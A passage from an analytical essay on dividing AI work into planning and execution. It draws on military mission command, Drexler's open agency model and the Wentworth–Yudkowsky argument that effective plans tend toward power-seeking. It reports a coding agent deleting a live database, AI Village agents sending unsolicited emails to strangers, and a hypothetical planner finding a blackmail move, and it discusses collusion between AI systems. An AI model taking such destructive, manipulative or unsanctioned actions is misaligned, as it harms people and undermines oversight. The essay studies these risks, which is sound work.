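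Spectators also gave most of the money the first time. The organisers set the same goal again in April 2026, with newer models and the chat room closed to humans, and the agents raised $510, less than the first time. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to a smaller audience. The newer agents produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, but they aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

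Tekofsky warns against treating the two runs as a controlled comparison, because an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty by 2026. The runs still show that an executor can get much better at making things without getting any better at achieving an outcome that other people control.

The missing details caused trouble too. The 2026 agents believed the earlier total was $232 and celebrated beating it, until an organiser told them it was nearly $2,000. A regular supporter complained that the agents' thank-you letter generator felt like lying, since the letters didn't come from the agents. The organisers also introduced a tool for requesting approval before unsolicited outreach. They had reason to do so. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, describes a man's anger at an unsolicited email from an AI Village agent thanking him for his contributions to computing.

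### Orders that leave the means open

Armies give subordinates open-ended steps on purpose. The U.S. Army doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) tells commanders to issue "mission orders", which state the result to achieve and leave the method to the subordinate. The most important part of the order is the commander's intent, which gives the purpose of the operation and the situation that should exist when it ends. The intent should be no longer than a brief paragraph, so that soldiers two levels down can remember it. The order also allocates resources and specifies who is to act, where and when.

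The manual leaves the means open because no single person knows enough, or can decide fast enough, to direct a battle in detail. It quotes a 1905 US regulation that warns against detailed instructions when circumstances may change before the order arrives, or when its author can't fully forecast the conditions in which someone will carry it out.

The right amount of detail can vary within one operation. In an air assault, the flight and landing need precise instructions because several units have to arrive in the right order, while the movement on the ground afterwards needs less detail. Detail is most useful here for coordinating different people's actions.

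One of the manual's examples is a letter that Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman in April 1864, during the American Civil War. Grant told Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston, get as far into enemy country as he could, and damage the enemy's resources for war. He said he would "leave you free to execute it in your own way", but asked Sherman to send him his plan of operations as early as possible. Within days, Sherman sent the plan, repeated the purpose in his own words and promised not to "let side issues draw me off". Grant could therefore check that Sherman had understood him before the campaign began. The AI Village agents got a goal about as broad, but they were easily distracted by side issues.

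The commander's intent gives subordinates something to judge by when their orders no longer fit. They still have to use judgment, so the manual's approach relies on competent people who have trained together, trust each other and share an understanding of the situation. The manual tells commanders to weigh the risk, the legal and ethical ambiguity, and their subordinates' level of training when deciding how much control to keep. Commanders can delegate authority but remain responsible for what their subordinates do.

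A manual describes how commanders ought to behave, and its examples are selected successes. War Room, a US Army War College publication, quotes three officers who wrote in 2019 that garrison bureaucracy was often at odds with the doctrine. Even an organisation that has decided to give its executors discretion may find it hard to do so.

### Systems that propose and people who choose

Grant chose the objective, and Sherman proposed a plan and carried it out. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) would give planning and execution to different systems. He argues that society can get the benefits of highly capable AI from a large collection of services that each perform particular tasks, without a single agent that plans and acts in pursuit of its own goals. Planning is one of these services.

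Drexler accepts that AI systems will make fast tactical decisions, such as steering a missile or trading shares, because a person would be too slow. But he thinks people can keep the final choice in high-level strategy and lose little, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A strategy can also include a fast response that people have approved in advance. His example is American nuclear strategy, which planners revised over decades even though it provides for an immediate counterattack.

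The planner should offer several options and set out their costs, benefits and risks, without pushing any one of them. Not pushing matters because a system that is rewarded for results has a reason to influence the choice. But Drexler also says that a decision maker short of time could scan a menu of good options and make a "quick, gut choice". The person would still formally be in charge, but whoever drew up the options would have made most of the decision.

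In a later essay, *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler describes the division of work more fully. Some models generate a variety of proposals, and others criticise and compare them. People use these criticisms to choose among the proposals, and separate agents then carry out limited tasks with schedules and budgets. Other systems monitor the results, and the plan may change in response.

Suppose a small charity needs £50,000 by March to reopen a clinic. One model proposes taking out a loan, another appealing to past donors, and a third applying to foundations. The critics point out that the clinic couldn't afford the loan repayments, and that the charity asked its donors for money last month. The director chooses the foundations. A writing agent gets ten hours to draft three applications, a second agent submits the ones the director approves, and a third reports the replies.

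None of these agents is told to secure £50,000. The writing agent is finished once it delivers three drafts, so it has no reason to look for money elsewhere, which is the main advantage of a bounded task.

Time and cost limits alone don't make a task safe, though, because an agent can do harm quickly and cheaply. The coding agent at PocketOS deleted a live database in nine seconds, and an agent could email a donor the promise of a board seat almost as fast. Somebody also has to limit what the agent can use, for example by giving the writing agent no access to email.

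### Who breaks up "cure cancer"

Drexler tests his proposal on a much larger goal from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who imagined someone telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer without harming people. Soares pointed out that this wording doesn't rule out stealing resources, covering the world in robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments, which are all refinements that nobody would find acceptable.

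Drexler replies that nobody needs to assign "cure cancer" as one task. Medical research already consists of many jobs. Some people develop techniques, run experiments or model biological systems, and others manage projects, allocate money or review proposals. Physicians treat patients, while regulators and legislatures oversee the field. AI systems could take over the technical and managerial jobs one at a time. People would keep close control over investment, experiments on living subjects and clinical use, where law and ethics already require it.

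In Drexler's account, much of the division of labour needed to "cure cancer" already exists, AI systems coordinate the work within it, and people choose between proposals, so no single planner breaks up the task. But somebody still has to notice when all the separate projects are going well and none of them is leading to a cure. That takes much of the judgment the original instruction called for, and Drexler assigns it to project management and resource allocation, which he expects AI systems to automate too, with human oversight.

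His answer also works better for medicine than for many other goals. Medical research has established roles, review boards and regulators. A new company that has to secure funding may have one founder and no procedures, so the planner would have to invent the roles as well as assign the tasks.

Drexler allows steps that require judgment from the executor. He argues that a system can do a task well without a formal definition of it. His example is translation, which systems learn to do well even though nobody has written down exactly what makes a translation good. He also expects that models predicting what people would approve of will help with planning. His executors can therefore be quite sophisticated, provided each has a limited job.

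### Too much to foresee or too much to hand over

This leaves a dilemma for anyone who hoped a planning service would avoid the need for an AI agent. If the executor is simple, the planner must foresee everything relevant that could happen and decide how to respond. If the plan is coarse, the executor has to do some of the planning, and may need the same abilities that made people reluctant to let the planner act.

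Suppose a person who knows only how the chess pieces move wants a written plan for beating a grandmaster. The plan could give a response to every move the grandmaster might make, but even with just 20 possible replies to each move, a ten-move plan would have to cover about 10 trillion sequences, which is impossible to write out. The plan could instead say "control the centre and attack the king", but that is useful only to someone who can already play.

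A comment on Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a blog post about the dangers of AI planning, suggests a way to keep each chess plan short without requiring any skill from the player. The planner could tell the player to open with a particular pawn, look at the board and then ask for another plan.

But the planner now chooses each move after seeing the opponent's last one. Together, the planner and the player behave like a chess-playing agent, and the player only moves the pieces. This differs from letting the planner move the pieces itself only if the player sometimes refuses a move, and someone who can't judge chess moves has little basis for refusing.

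Drexler's open agency deals with the problem in a similar way. Its agents act in small increments, and the plan is revised as monitoring results come in, so nobody has to foresee everything. At the charity, the replies from the first three foundations are fed back into the planning models to generate options for the next step.

If all three refuse, the planners will suggest three more foundations or a different kind of appeal, and this may continue until the money arrives. No single executor pursues the £50,000, but the repeated cycle of proposing, choosing and revising amounts to pursuing it. The director is part of that cycle and can end it by deciding that the clinic isn't worth more effort. A director who says "keep going until we have the money" and approves every proposal has in effect recreated the agent that the division of roles was supposed to avoid. This could easily happen, given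 how readily people approve coding agents' requests.

### A dangerous plan for a harmless executor

A different objection to planning services is that the plan itself may be the dangerous part. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks making advanced AI safe is extremely hard, argued this in a written dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Raemon tries to explain the objection by retelling a conversation with another researcher, John Wentworth.

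Wentworth asks Raemon to imagine a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with almost anything difficult. Most ways of acquiring them conflict with human values, which are complicated and therefore easy to violate. This is true before anyone picks a plan or acts on one. Wentworth thinks the problem comes from the difficulty of finding a plan that is both effective and acceptable, and that people wrongly attribute it to the AI that decides and acts.

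Raemon gives two reasons why having people read the plans and reject the bad ones might not work. People may not be able to tell which plans are bad, and there may be so many bad ones that they never reach a good one.

The commenter who suggested asking for one chess move at a time also gives an example of how a very simple step could be bad. A planner searching for whatever is most likely to win tells the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, then come back for another plan. The grandmaster takes the question as a threat to reveal an affair and loses on purpose.

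The player can carry out this instruction without interpreting anything, and wouldn't notice the blackmail by reading it. A plan detailed enough for anyone to follow can therefore still be too obscure to check. Perseverance's engineers could check a detailed route because they had a simulator of the rover. Predicting the effect of the question about Madrid would have required an equally good model of the grandmaster.

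In the comments on Raemon's post, Ngo suggested replacing "cure cancer" with other goals, such as beating a grandmaster at chess, founding a billion-dollar company, or taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, but it clearly fails for chess, since chess programs search for winning plans without trying to take over anything. Ngo was willing to concede the argument for taking over the galaxy. Anyone who applies it to cancer therefore has to show that curing cancer is more like taking over the galaxy than like winning at chess.

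Other commenters suggested ways to tell which tasks an AI could do safely. One suggested that safety depends on how hard the task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Another said that chess programs are safe because their programmers can fully describe the moves the programs are allowed to search. A third thought that building a company with a real product, in an industry with strong competitors, would probably take a dangerous system, because outwitting competitors is close to outwitting people in general.

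Ngo still asked why the danger should begin at one level of difficulty and not at half or twice that level. He was interested in the first AI that could do a given task, and hoped it might be much better at science than at gaining power. Humans have both abilities, but evolution selected them strongly for pursuing goals in the world, and developers needn't train an AI the same way. He reported that Yudkowsky was less hopeful because Yudkowsky considers intelligence and agency very closely linked.

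Wentworth's argument about search shows that a simple executor doesn't make a plan safe, but it is less convincing as a prediction of what a planning service will propose. Wentworth counts all possible plans, but no real planner picks from them at random. A language model trained on human writing is more likely to suggest a grant application than a kidnapping, partly because people have written far more about grant applications as a way to raise money. The risk should grow as people reward planners for results they can't explain, since that favours effective plans over familiar ones.

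The AI Village agents are weak evidence either way. They didn't use ruthless methods to raise money, but they also had trouble sending email, so they don't show what a highly capable planner would do with the same goal.

Fundraising is more like the question about Madrid than like ordinary chess. Nobody can list the permitted moves in advance, because the work is largely influencing people. A planner that searches hard for the words most likely to produce a donation may find flattery, pressure or a misleading statistic, and an executor that only pastes the text into an email will send any of these.

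### General intelligence inside the services

One could object that dividing the work only hides the problem. If every service is narrow, nobody will be able to combine their outputs into a cure for cancer. If the services together can produce a cure, then one of them, or the system that coordinates them, must be capable of general planning, and people will have to control it as they would any other powerful AI.

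Drexler largely accepts the second possibility. He says the open agency model describes roles and the relationships between them, and "arbitrarily-capable models" could fill any or all of the roles. He relies on how people organise these models, not on the models being weak. The model that writes a plan doesn't approve it, the one that approves it doesn't carry it out, and none of them has an unlimited task.

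Companies do something similar when they stop the person who orders goods from also approving the payment. Both employees may be capable of fraud, but fraud is harder when it takes two people. This protection fails if they make the same mistake or work together. Drexler argues that collusion between AI systems would require unusual and fragile conditions, and he wants the proposers and critics to be diverse.

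Shared mistakes may be the more common danger, as they were among de Prony's computers. If one model fills every role, the critic may approve a bad plan for the same reason the planner proposed it. In the AgentCARD tests, a weaker model's review could also make a stronger model's plans worse. A charity that wants useful criticism therefore needs a critic that is different from the planner and good enough to understand the plan.

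Dividing the work doesn't get rid of general intelligence, as the objection says, but that doesn't show the division is useless. People can inspect a written plan more easily than a decision inside a model, and a bounded task limits how far a mistake can go before someone notices it. Drexler claims only that such arrangements make failures less catastrophic and let imperfect safety techniques work better.

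### When judgment shrinks

When the executor no longer decides something, someone else often has to decide it instead, but there are two ways to reduce the total amount of judgment required.

One decision can be reused many times, as each of de Prony's formulas was. For example, the director can approve a one-page description of the clinic and have a program attach it to 40 applications, without anyone having to use judgment again for each form.

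A decision can also be unnecessary because every permitted refinement is acceptable, as with the delivery robot's equally close squares. If the 40 applications all have the same deadline, the order in which the program sends them may not matter. A simple executor can then send them without anyone choosing the order.

The claim that judgment only moves is strongest when other people respond to the plan. A foundation may make a new demand because it has read the charity's application, whereas a rock on Mars doesn't react to Perseverance's approach. The claim is also strong when important facts appear only during execution, as when agents had to open financial documents to see what was in them. The planner can't settle such matters beforehand, so the executor has to decide them on the spot or return them to someone else.

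General rules can reduce the judgment needed even here. The director could decide that the charity never accepts money with conditions about whom it employs, and any executor that can recognise such a condition could then decline the offer. But the rule will sometimes reject a grant the charity should accept. For example, a foundation might insist that the clinic employ a qualified nurse, which the charity was going to do anyway. The director has to decide whether the time saved is worth occasionally losing such a grant.

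### What remains of "secure funding"

The clinic's £50,000 breaks into parts that need very different executors:

| Part of the job | What the executor may have to decide | Suitable executor |
|---|---|---|
| Find foundations that fund clinics in the region | Nothing, if a database records both facts | A search program |
| Draft an application | What to emphasise and what the charity can truthfully promise | A person or capable model, with the director's approval |
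| Submit the approved text | Nothing, if the form matches the text | A simple program that stops when something doesn't match |
| Answer a foundation's question | Whether the approved documents answer it | A person or capable model that can pass the question on |
| Respond to an offer with conditions | Whether the money is worth the conditions | The director |

Dividing the job this way removes a good deal of judgment from the first and third parts, and requires the director to approve the draft from the second before it can do any harm. The planner can also add the intent and limits that a mission order would contain: the money is for reopening the clinic by March, the charity must not exaggerate its results, and only the director may accept conditions.

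The fourth part shows why even a simple rule for handing problems back needs a capable executor. To follow the instruction "Refer anything unusual to the director", the executor has to recognise what is unusual. If a foundation asks how many patients the clinic treated last year, the executor can copy the number from the annual report. If the foundation asks whether the charity "expects to continue all its current programmes", the executor has to notice that this may be the start of a negotiation.

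Suppose that it is, and the foundation offers £60,000 on condition that the charity closes its mobile health service. The director asked for £50,000 to reopen the clinic, without stating whether the clinic is worth more than the mobile service, and may never have compared them. A better planner could have predicted that some foundation would make an offer like this and asked the director about it in advance. It couldn't have inferred the answer from the director's instructions, because the director may have to talk to the staff and patients of both services before deciding.
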